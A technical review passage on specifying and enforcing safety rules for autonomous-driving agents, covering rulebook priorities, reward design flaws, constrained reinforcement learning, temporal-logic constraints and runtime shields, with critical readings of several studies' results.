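Reviewing every possible order of individual rules isn't practical. Chang and colleagues note that their 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they put similar rules into groups and rank the groups. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen groups.

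### Relaxing the lowest priorities first

A rulebook ranks possible drives, but the car still needs a way to find a good one. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) calculate steering and acceleration directly from the ranked rules. Most of them worked at Motional and the rest at Boston University. Their method requires any two rules to be either ranked or equal in priority, and it groups equal rules together.

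The program first looks for a drive that obeys every rule. If there isn't one, it allows violations of the lowest-priority group of rules and tries again. If that fails, it enforces that group again and relaxes the next one up, then relaxes both together. It continues upwards this way until it finds a drive. It never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking. Three groups give at most 8 combinations to try, but 12 groups would give up to 4,096.

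The priorities determine which rules the car may break, but weights still affect how badly it breaks them. Once the program has relaxed some rules, it minimises a weighted sum of their squared relaxations, along with the control effort and the error in following the planned path.

Xiao and colleagues also compare drives differently from Censi and colleagues. They first compare the highest-ranked group of rules that each drive violates. If it is the same group, they compare each drive's worst score within it, and if those scores are equal, they treat the drives as equivalent. So if two drives pass too close to a pedestrian by the same amount and one also crosses the lane line, Xiao and colleagues rate them equally, while Censi and colleagues rate the drive that stays in lane as better. A team that says it "uses rulebooks" should specify which comparison it means.

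The test used three simulated scenarios and eight rules. The rules covered clearance from pedestrians, parked vehicles and moving vehicles, staying in the drivable area and the lane, maximum and minimum speed, and smooth driving. No drive could obey all eight rules in any scenario, but each time the program found a drive that broke only the minimum speed rule, which had the lowest priority. The violation scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.539 in the first scenario and 0.646 in the second.

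The third scenario closely resembled the van problem. A pedestrian was getting out of a parked vehicle, and the program's best drive was to stop behind it. Xiao and colleagues thought this might not be desirable, so they relaxed lane keeping and smooth driving as well. The car then drove round the parked vehicle, with scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. But their ranking placed lane keeping above minimum speed, which made this drive worse than stopping. They had to override the ranking to get the behaviour they wanted, which suggests that the ranking needed changing.

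Xiao and colleagues also used the method to judge hand-sketched drives. A drive failed if the program could find a better one, and all three failed. In the second scenario, for example, the sketched drive came slightly too close to a pedestrian, and the program found an alternative that didn't. They acknowledge that this test could fail a drive even if the alternative is only trivially better. The three simulations show that the method can produce reasonable drives, but they give little evidence of how well it would work in heavy traffic or with faulty sensor readings.

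### Who should set the priorities

In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the priority order of the rules determines which vehicle the car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the planner swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives the car more time to slow down. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than it would have hit the other one.

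A company has an interest in ranking the rules so that its car is not at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers. Manufacturers could then set the lower priorities. This seems right for choices about who gets hurt, but regulators are unlikely to rank 200 rules, and someone has to rank the rest in the meantime.

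Lawyers can say which rules are binding and what exceptions the law allows. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025), which considers how to adapt a British autonomous vehicle for the United States, sorts traffic rules into four priority levels by legal force. This is useful for checking compliance, but a rule's legal force doesn't measure how dangerous it is to break the rule. If a solid line were binding and the clearance from cyclists only advisory, this ordering would put staying behind the line above leaving cyclists enough room.

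Public opinion is another possible guide. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) collected people's preferences between different drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Chang and colleagues' ranked groups matched about 81% of these preferences. A typical annotator matched the overall preference about 84% of the time, so a much better result may not be possible. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving higher because it increased the clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. When Chang and colleagues redefined one rule to check only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed.

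Chang and colleagues also want the order of the rules to depend on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road, and for a car with weak brakes, clearance might get a higher priority. The shared specification should include these changes and the conditions that trigger them, which matter as much as the order itself.

Safety engineers are well placed to propose the upper part of the order, since they have analysed which violations lead to harm. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) connects rulebooks to the functional specification, which safety engineers already work on as the starting point of the ISO 21448 process. Developers know which scores the car can calculate in time and where an order would leave the car stationary. Neither group should assume that the other shares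 its priorities. Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc put collision avoidance in their top tier but following distance in their lowest, below passenger comfort. Xiao and colleagues rank clearance from moving vehicles, including the one ahead, above both comfort and lane keeping. An agent built on the first order might accept a short gap to avoid uncomfortable braking, while an agent built on the second would have to brake.

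A team can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. If the van rulebook doesn't rank cyclist clearance against lane keeping, it doesn't determine whether the van should cross the line or squeeze past the cyclist. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave the choice to developers. They tried both orders with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary, and with lane keeping first, it stayed in lane but passed too close to the vehicle.

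In nuTonomy's process, developers resolve the remaining ambiguities before the car is on the road, until every rule has a place in a single order, because the planner requires one. If nobody does this deliberately, the car's choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as which path the software found first. Safety engineers should therefore go through the uncompared pairs beforehand and ask whether they would accept either rule giving way. They might if the object at the side of the road is a cardboard box, but if it is a cyclist, they would have to rank the two rules.

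## Building the rules into training

Once a team has agreed on its rules and their priorities, a developer still has to train an agent that follows them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the three main ways to use a rule are to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks it, to set a separate limit on how much the agent may break it, and to track the agent's progress through a temporal-logic formula.

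### A penalty in the reward

With a penalty, the training algorithm looks for the agent that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − w vₜ)]

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t, vₜ is the size of the violation at that step, and w is the weight the developer gives to violations. As before, γ makes later steps count for less, and E means the average over many drives.

For the following-distance rule, the developer can calculate vₜ from the rule's robustness at that moment. A car that is 6 metres too close has a robustness of −6, so vₜ is 6. The developer should set vₜ to zero whenever the car complies, because otherwise the agent could earn points by staying 200 metres behind the car ahead.

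The weight is harder to choose. It determines how much safety the agent will trade for progress, even if the developer never thinks of it that way. If w is 0.01 and the agent makes ten decisions a second, it loses 0.6 points per second for driving 6 metres too close. The agent might gain more than that from a short gap, for example because other cars can't cut in and slow it down, and it would then learn to tailgate.

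### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined how researchers set these exchange rates. They reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications on RL for autonomous driving and studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first five means the function has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

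1. Unsafe shaping: the reward encourages a particular way of driving instead of measuring results. Thirteen of the 19 did this.
2. Wrong preferences: the reward function gives a higher score to a drive that people agree is worse. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test scored a crash halfway to the destination above staying parked.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the reward function favours driving over staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate. All nine failed.
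4. Loopholes: the agent learns to collect reward without doing its job, for example by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues found no blatant cases, perhaps because developers had already noticed and fixed them.
5. Missing attributes: the reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort. All ten did.
6. Redundant attributes: the reward counts the same harm twice.
7. Trial and error: the developer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well, which may only work in the situations they tried. All eight research teams that described their process had done this.
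8. Incomplete description: the publication omits details such as the time step or what ends a drive. Nine of the ten did.

The original CARLA reward, which had no term for following distance, also fails the second check. Suppose a car drives 500 metres of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully out of its lane and is wrecked. It earns 500 points for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. It ends with about 501 points, while a parked car gets zero.

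For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would still score higher if the car crashed about once per kilometre. They estimate this is 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States crashes.

These results don't mean that the trained agents crashed that often. The calculations also rely on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game. The ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely date from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show what companies use now. But the faults are so large that more realistic assumptions probably wouldn't remove them.

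### A collision penalty that is too small

One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. The function may look cautious because the collision penalty is ten times the reward for crossing.

Suppose the agent can cut through a small gap in traffic now, or wait ten seconds and cross safely. Crossing takes four seconds. If it goes now and succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it crashes halfway across, it scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. If it waits, it loses another 0.5 points and scores 0.3.

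With a crash probability of p, the expected score for going now is

0.8(1 − p) − 10.1p = 0.8 − 10.9p

This is higher than 0.3 whenever p is below about 4.6%, so an agent that learns its task perfectly will accept a 3% chance of a crash to save ten seconds. To make it wait unless the risk was below one in a million, the developer would need a collision penalty of about 500,000 points.

An agent that is just starting to learn crashes so often that such a large collision penalty could teach it never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

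Knox and colleagues' first check creates a difficulty for shared safety rules. They want the reward to measure outcomes, such as collisions, and they count rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping. By that standard, a penalty for tailgating is also shaping. Their concern is reasonable, since an agent might brake dangerously hard to restore its gap. But a safety engineer can't wait for collisions to find out whether the agent follows too closely, and Knox and colleagues themselves list obeying the law among the things that matter. Keeping the rule separate from the reward for the journey would be sensible, because everyone could then see what each contributes.

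### A limit on the cost

A cost limit provides this separation. The developer records violations as a cost and asks the training algorithm to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ L

J_R is the expected total reward for a drive, J_C is the expected total cost, and L is the limit. The cost might be the number of seconds the gap is too short. A safety engineer can understand and argue about a limit of five seconds per drive much more easily than a weight of 0.01.

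The most common way to solve this problem is with a Lagrange multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The multiplier λ is a price for violations that changes during training. The algorithm trains the agent to maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − L)

After each round of training, it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − L))

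The step size α controls how quickly the penalty λ changes. Suppose the limit is an average of 5 seconds of tailgating per drive, α is 0.02 and λ starts at zero. In the first round the agent averages 25 seconds, 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.02 × 20 to 0.4 points per second. The agent now loses points for tailgating, and in the second round its average falls to 15 seconds. λ rises by another 0.2 to 0.6. If the average then falls to 5 seconds, λ stays at 0.6. If it falls to 3, λ drops to 0.56 and the agent can give more weight to making progress.

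A team can give every rule its own limit and penalty. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) does this for a planner that trains against hostile traffic, partly to keep the planner from driving off the road to escape an attacker. Its method puts most of the weight on whichever rule the planner violates most. That may not be the rule with the highest priority, so a team with a rulebook would have to check that this weighting doesn't conflict with the rulebook's priorities.

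The limit applies to an average, so an agent can meet it despite a bad drive. An agent that drives perfectly nine times and tailgates for 50 seconds on the tenth drive meets the five-second limit exactly. One response is to let the penalty depend on the situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor Critic, which replaces the single multiplier λ with λ(s), a separate penalty weight for each state s. Training could then penalize tailgating more heavily on a wet bend than on a dry, straight road.

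If the collision limit were zero, the update above could never lower the penalty weight, because the cost is never negative. The agent would also have less to learn from as collisions became rarer. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this sparse cost signal is the main reason cost-limit methods often fail to reach zero violations.

### Tracking a temporal-logic formula

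Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Under the rule with a grace period for cut-ins, a 40-metre gap is acceptable three seconds after another car cuts in but not nine seconds after. The two moments may look identical to an agent that sees only the current positions and speeds, so it can't learn which one breaks the rule.

An automaton solves this by tracking the relevant history. For the cut-in rule, it could have three states: normal, recovering and violated. A cut-in moves it from normal to recovering and starts an eight-second countdown. If the agent restores the gap in time, the automaton returns to normal. Otherwise it moves to violated and outputs a cost. The agent's observation includes the automaton's current state and the countdown.

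*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with cost limits. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a popular RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent. Software turns each linear temporal logic (LTL) formula into an automaton that runs alongside the agent. When the agent breaks a rule, the automaton issues a cost, and each rule has its own multiplier. For rules about reaching a goal, the automaton keeps issuing a cost until the agent reaches it.

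How well this training works depends on how well the formulas express the safety rules. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is G (intersection → F green), which requires that entering an intersection is eventually followed by a green light. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula as long as the light changes later, so training on it would not teach an agent to stop.

They tested their method in one of CARLA's towns with three training runs of 100,000 steps for each type of agent. They compared a strict version, with a cost limit of 0.02, and a relaxed one, with a limit of 0.1, with several alternatives:

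| Agent | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without safety rules | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with an ordinary cost limit | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO with LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO with LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

The strict version's collision rate was 45% lower than plain PPO's. But the results varied widely, and three runs are too few to show that the difference is real. All the agents also drove poorly, since even the best one completed less than a quarter of its route.

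Other results in the paper weaken the case further. Zhang and colleagues describe a rival agent as reckless partly because it had 164.3 collisions, but their own strict version had 154.3 and plain PPO had only 8.0. They don't explain how these counts fit with the collision rates. The strict version's average cost of 0.25 also exceeded its limit of 0.02, if the two are on the same scale. A variant that penalised only collisions, without temporal logic, completed 0.269 of its route on average, slightly more than the best LTL agent, though its results varied even more.

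Checking the rules during training added less than 1% to the training time in the CARLA experiment. The experiment doesn't show that temporal logic makes a driving agent safer. A much better test of that would use competent agents and a rule that needs memory, such as the cut-in rule.

### Looking for a warning before the collision

In many driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until impact, so an agent approaching a barrier gets no direct warning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to supply one with CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a description. Their framework, VLM-Safe-RL, compares images of the scene with descriptions of good and bad situations, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

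A match with the good descriptions adds a small bonus to the reward. The scores for the bad descriptions help set the multiplier, which ideally rises when the agent is getting into danger. The actual cost of collisions stays the same.

Tetteh and Fleming compared this framework with ordinary PPO with a cost limit. They set the limit at 25 per drive and called any drive with a cost above 100 a catastrophe. The main tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with more traffic and larger maps at each higher level of difficulty. Bullet is a separate simulator in which a car must reach a goal among hazards.

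| Test | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, cost limit only | Catastrophes, VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The catastrophe rate on the Hard level fell by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval: 3.2 to 21.8). On the Easy level it more than doubled, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. The size of the improvement on the Hard level is also uncertain, because a second set of agents trained with the same settings had a catastrophe rate on that level that differed from the first set's by 8.2 points.

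Some of the improvement may have come from driving less, since an agent that barely moves is unlikely to hit anything. On the Hard level, 28.6% of the VLM-Safe-RL drives had no cost but also earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary method.

In a simulated racing task, the framework didn't provide the warning it was designed for. Tetteh and Fleming checked the CLIP scores in the 1 to 40 steps before collisions, and none rose. On average, the scores were lower shortly before contact than at other times. The researchers didn't run this check in MetaDrive, so they can't rule out some warning there.

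The multiplier, λ, couldn't have used a warning anyway, because the software averaged the scores over each round of training before updating λ, which removed all information about when the danger occurred. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the CLIP term and recalculated the updates, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. So the multiplier can't explain the improvement on the Hard level, which leaves the reward bonus as the main difference between the two methods.

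A following-distance rule is a simpler way to give the agent early warning. As a car closes in on a stationary lorry, the required gap exceeds the actual gap well before the impact, and the shortfall grows. The developer can penalise the agent for the shortfall at every step. The rule won't provide early warning of every hazard, but a safety engineer can check exactly when it starts to apply.

### Training perception on the rules

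Developers can also use the rules to train the part of the car that detects other road users. They usually score a detector on how many objects it gets right, so missing a parked car on the far side of the road counts the same as missing a lorry straight ahead. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) instead scored mistakes by their effect on the car's driving.

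They connected an object detector to a fixed controller in CARLA and measured violations of four rules: avoid collisions, keep clear of obstacles, don't brake unnecessarily and keep making progress. If a wrong detection contributed to a violation, the software replaced it with the correct answer and gave that correction more weight when the violation was worse. The reward was

β × (perception reward) + (1 − β) × (rule reward)

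where β is a number from 0 to 1. They trained one detector on the perception reward alone, one on the rule reward alone and one on a mixture.

The clearance rule uses the RSS formula, but Fan and colleagues set the response time to zero for simplicity. With both cars at 25 m/s and the same braking rates as in the earlier 78-metre example, the rule requires a gap of only 39 metres.

They tested the detectors on a new map, in clear weather and in fog. None of the detectors had trained in fog. Lower violation scores are better:

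| Detector trained on | Collision, clear | Clearance, clear | Collision, fog | Clearance, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reward | 42.8 | 56.8 | 303.6 | 171.4 |
| Rule reward | 25.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 81.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 54.2 | 86.1 | 73.1 |

Training on the rules made a modest difference in clear weather and a large one in fog. The effect also varied by object. In clear weather, the detector trained on the rules was 84% accurate on vehicles ahead in the same lane, which the rules covered, compared with 54% for the detector trained on perception alone. On other objects it was less accurate, at 58% compared with 66%. Those other objects would include a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, so the car could be more likely to miss hazards that the rules leave out.

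This is promising, but the experiment was small. The training used 100 short drives, about 17 minutes of simulated driving in total. Fan and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable the differences are.

### What the safety engineer needs back

A safety engineer can learn very little from the total reward, which a developer will naturally look at after training. An agent that earns 1,000 points for progress and breaks no rules has the same total as one that earns 1,200 and loses 200 for tailgating.

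The total reward can also include points that have nothing to do with driving well. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing task, one group of agents had a logged reward of 31.8, but almost all of it came from the CLIP bonus. Without the bonus, the agents scored 0.06 when tested.

The developer should therefore report violations separately for each rule. In Fan and colleagues' results for fog, for example, the detector trained only on the rules had the lowest total violation score, but the one trained on both rewards did better on clearance. The total also adds squared speeds to distances in metres, so its size has no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates for seven kinds of event, including speeding and leaving the lane, but their main results give only the collision figures, so a safety engineer couldn't use those results to support a claim about speeding.

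For the following-distance rule, a useful report would include:

- how many violations occurred per hour and per kilometre, how long they lasted and how short the gap became
- the worst drives as well as the average
- how far the agent drove and how much of its route it completed
- how much the results varied between training runs
- the limit, the final multiplier and the exact version of the rule

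The distance matters because a low cost can mean that the agent hardly moved. In the racing task, none of 1,000 test drives completed the first stage of the route, and the groups with lower costs had mostly travelled shorter distances. The final multiplier shows how much reward the agent gives up to stay within the limit. If the multiplier is still rising when training ends, the limit may be impossible to meet or may conflict with another rule.

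### The violations that remain

Training with penalties or cost limits can make violations rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. With a penalty, the agent can still gain by breaking a rule if the reward is large enough. An average cost limit allows some violations. Even an agent that never broke a rule in training may break one in an unfamiliar situation. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only whether training settles near a stable point, and the agent may still break rules there.

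Training may not need to prevent every violation if a shield checks the agent's actions on the road. It would then only need to reduce how often the shield has to act. For example, if training reduced the number of times an agent chose an unsafe gap from 40 an hour to four, the shield would make far fewer sudden corrections.

This is plausible, but none of these experiments measures it. Zhang and colleagues compare their LTL agents with shielded agents, but they don't add a shield to their own agents or count how often the shields intervened. Tetteh and Fleming count costs and Fan and colleagues count violations, both without a shield. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap by training one agent with the rules and one without, giving both the same shield, and counting the corrections per hour.

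The result would also depend on whether training and the shield use the same threshold. An agent trained to keep at least 30 metres may settle at exactly 30, since its rule doesn't require more. If the shield requires 32 metres to allow for radar error, it would intervene almost constantly, even though the agent had learned its rule perfectly. The developer should train the agent on the shield's threshold plus a small margin.

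## Enforcing the rules while the agent drives

A shield is a component between the agent and the vehicle's controls. It checks each action the agent chooses against the safety rules and replaces any that would break them. It can therefore stop unsafe choices the agent still makes after training from reaching the brakes or accelerator.

### How a shield works

Each time the agent makes a decision, the shield goes through four steps:

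1. It reads the state of the road and the action the agent proposes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the gap is 70 metres, and the agent proposes to accelerate.
2. It checks the rules. With the first set of RSS values from the earlier worked example, the car needs a gap of 78 metres, so accelerating would break the rule.
3. It passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. Here it might brake instead.
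4. It logs any intervention, with the state, the proposed action, the rule and the replacement.

The shield needs the agent's action but not the reasons for it, so safety engineers can own the rules while developers own the agent. If the developers retrain the network, the shield can stay the same as long as the new agent chooses from the same list of actions. If the safety engineers raise a threshold, the developers don't have to retrain the agent, although an agent that learned the old threshold will trigger more interventions. Developers can see in the log where their agent still chooses badly.

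### The Bergamo enforcer

In 2025, ABZ, a conference on formal methods, set a case study on a safety controller for highway driving. It came with a requirements document, a simulator called highway-env and several trained agents. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues describe the University of Bergamo's entry in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. The entry wrapped the supplied agents in a shield called an enforcer.

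They used two kinds of agent. The base agent had been trained with rewards for speed and staying in the right-hand lane, and penalties for collisions. The adversarial agent had been trained with rewards for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes. Both chose from five actions: faster, slower, idle, left and right.

The enforcer has three goals, which are to keep a safe distance, to travel far, and to keep to the rightmost free lane. Bombarda and colleagues wrote four rules for them:

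- Go super safe: brake if the gap is no more than a worst-case RSS distance, calculated as if the car were at top speed and the vehicle ahead were stationary.
- Go safe: brake if the gap is no more than the RSS distance for the current speeds.
- Go fast safely: speed up if the gap is well above the RSS distance, for example 70% above it.
- Keep right: move right if the lane on the right is free.

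The first two rules are alternatives. If the RSS distance is 78 metres, an enforcer using the second and third rules brakes when the gap is 78 metres or less and speeds up when it is more than about 133 metres. Between those distances, the agent decides what to do.

(The paper also describes the speed-up threshold as a percentage of the RSS distance, "e.g., 70%". Read literally, that would put it at 55 metres, and the enforcer would have to brake and speed up at once between 55 and 78. Only the first description fits the properties the team verified.)

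Adding the lane rule produced a conflict because the rules all run at the same time and write to a single output. If the gap is 60 metres and the right-hand lane is free, one rule outputs "slower" and another outputs "right". Bombarda and colleagues fixed this by making the conditions mutually exclusive, so the enforcer brakes only if the gap is too short and the right-hand lane is not free.

This repair ranks changing lanes above braking. A rulebook would make this priority visible, but here it is an extra "if" inside the braking rule. A safety engineer should look at it closely, because the car observes only vehicles in front of it, and the enforcer counts the lane as free if the car would detect none ahead there. The enforcer could therefore steer the car into the path of a faster vehicle coming up from behind.

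The team tested the rules on hand-written scenarios and then used a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state a model can reach. It couldn't prove the properties in their original temporal-logic form, but it succeeded when the team restated them as simpler invariants. One invariant is that whenever the gap is no more than the RSS distance, the next command is "slower". The proof shows that the enforcer issues the right command, but not that the car avoids a collision.

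### Crashes, distance and computing time

Each test run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, with one or two decisions per second. These are the crashes across both decision rates:

| Agent and road | Without enforcer | With enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one lane | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 runs |
| Adversarial, one lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Base, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Adversarial, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

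The adversarial agent is a good test of the fixed interface, since the same rules worked on an agent that had learned to crash. But it accounts for 200 of the 210 crashes without the enforcer. For an agent trying to drive well, the evidence is ten crashes in 100 three-lane runs without the enforcer and none in 100 with it. Zero crashes in 100 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

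The choice of rule made a large difference to how far the car travelled. For the base agent in one lane, with one decision per second, the averages were:

| Rules | Distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | – |
| Go super safe | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Go safe | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Go safe and go fast safely | 1.44 km | 40% |

With the super-safe rule, the base agent drove 80 metres in 100 seconds. The enforcer braked until the vehicle ahead was out of view and then switched off, because it only acts when it detects a vehicle. The base agent tends to slow down on an empty road, so it then stopped. The adversarial agent, which always tries to go faster, covered 1.34 km under the same rule. An enforcer's effect on progress therefore depends partly on the agent it is paired with.

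At one decision per second, enforcing the keep-right rule raised the adversarial agent's distance in the right-hand lane from 0.09 to 0.83 km but lowered the base agent's from 1.79 to 1.34 km. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the base agent had already learned to stay right, while the enforcer moves the car right only when the lane is completely free.

The highest average computing overhead was 6.07 seconds for a run with 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary PC. That includes starting and stopping the model and sending it web requests. A car at 25 m/s travels about 0.8 metres in 30 milliseconds. The team calls the overhead negligible, which is fair at two decisions per second, but at ten per second it would take up nearly a third of the time available for each decision.

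### When the safe distance is longer than the view

The car in the case study can detect vehicles up to 200 metres ahead. Bombarda and colleagues assume that the required distance may exceed this range, even with almost no response time.

The simulator's target speeds go up to 40 m/s (144 km/h). With braking of 4 m/s², as in the earlier example, a car at that speed needs 40² / 8 = 200 metres to stop once it starts braking. With a response time of one second, it needs 240 metres in total, even if it doesn't accelerate during that second. The enforcer is inactive until a stationary lorry comes into view, and by then the gap could already be 40 metres too short.

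No following-distance rule can fix this, because the car has nothing to measure the distance to. The team would need another rule that makes the car drive as if a stationary vehicle were at the edge of its view. With the earlier RSS values, that rule would cap the car's speed at about 34 m/s.

The car also detects only the four nearest vehicles ahead, in any lane. This caused the one crash with the enforcer on. Vehicles in other lanes filled all four places, so the car detected the nearest vehicle in its own lane only after overtaking one of them. At one decision per second, that was too late to avoid a crash. The team saw no crashes at two decisions per second, including in 50 extra runs, though they accept that rare failures may still occur.

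### Other readings of the same requirements

A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology interpreted the same case study differently. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) aims to prove mathematically that the car never hits another vehicle in its lane, however long it drives.

The proof relies on a check of each proposed action. An action is safe if the car could take it until its next decision, then brake at the rate it can guarantee, and still stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. Otherwise the car must brake. A car that starts with enough room and always follows this rule will have enough room at the next decision, and therefore at every later one.

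This is close to RSS, but it uses the acceleration the agent proposes instead of the maximum. In the example with a 70-metre gap, the car needs 78 metres if it accelerates but only 64 if it holds a steady 25 m/s. The Bergamo rule would make the car brake, but the Karlsruhe rule would let it keep its speed.

The two teams also disagreed about what the actions mean. According to the requirements document, "faster" accelerates the car and "slower" brakes it. In the simulator settings used for the supplied agents, these commands change a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards it. If the car is doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, "slower" lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. Prebet and colleagues show in their conference slides that "faster" can likewise make the car brake.

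| | Bombarda and colleagues | Prebet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Supplied with the case study | Newly trained, with changed simulator settings |
| Authority for what an action does | The simulator | The requirements document |
| Vehicle ahead | Drives as the simulator programs it | May brake as hard as possible at any time |
| Proved | The enforcer issues the right command | Two cars in one lane never collide |
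| Tested on | One and three lanes | One lane |

Because Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied agents, their "slower" command probably worked through the target speed as well. If so, their enforcer could issue exactly the command the model checker had verified and the car could still briefly accelerate. A shared interface has to define what each action does to the vehicle, as well as what to call it. (The teams also cite different versions of the requirements document, so some of their differences may come from the text itself.)

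A third entry, *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025), treats safety as a matter of degree. It models the other vehicles as an unpredictable environment and analyses how well its agent copes with disturbances. It uses statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs whether a property holds. This method can cover messier traffic than a proof can, but it leaves some chance of error.

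### What the Karlsruhe shields did

Prebet and colleagues ran their trained network 1,000 times in the simulator's ordinary traffic without a crash. It still needed a shield, because the simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had hardly any practice with emergencies. When the researchers made the vehicle ahead brake hard and limited the car to its guaranteed braking rate, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

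They tried two ways of enforcing the proved rule. The first replaces every unsafe action with braking. The second removes the unsafe actions from the list and lets the network take its favourite among the rest. The figures are average rewards, with crash rates in brackets:

| Traffic | No shield | Braking fallback | Best remaining action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63 (0%) | 16.72 (0%) | 17.63 (0%) |
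| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 5.44 (99.6%) | 16.47 (0%) | 16.47 (0%) |

The second method didn't reduce the agent's performance in ordinary traffic and prevented every crash in the emergencies. It's a better design wherever the agent can rank its actions, because it overrides the agent no more than it has to. The starting positions favoured both shields, though, since every run began when a crash was still avoidable.

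More training didn't remove the need for a shield. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 hard-braking runs. They then used a tool that searches a network's whole range of inputs for unsafe choices. When they started simulations from the cases the tool found, the network crashed 8,713 times with hard braking and 4,852 times in ordinary traffic.

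In a few of these cases the car crashed even though it was braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator caused these crashes because it calculates movement in steps rather than continuously. The crashes disappeared when the researchers made the steps smaller.

### One rule in AgentSpec

Both teams wrote their rules in specialist formal languages, which a safety engineer may find hard to read. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a simpler notation. They designed it for agents built on large language models and also applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Every rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Their rule for preventing collisions reads roughly as follows:

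- Trigger: `state_change`. The software considers the rule whenever the situation on the road changes.
- Check: `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)`. The rule applies only if the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away.
- Enforce: `follow_dist(10)`, `yield_dist(15)`, `overtake_dist(20)` and two settings for obstacles. The car's planner must now keep these distances, in metres.

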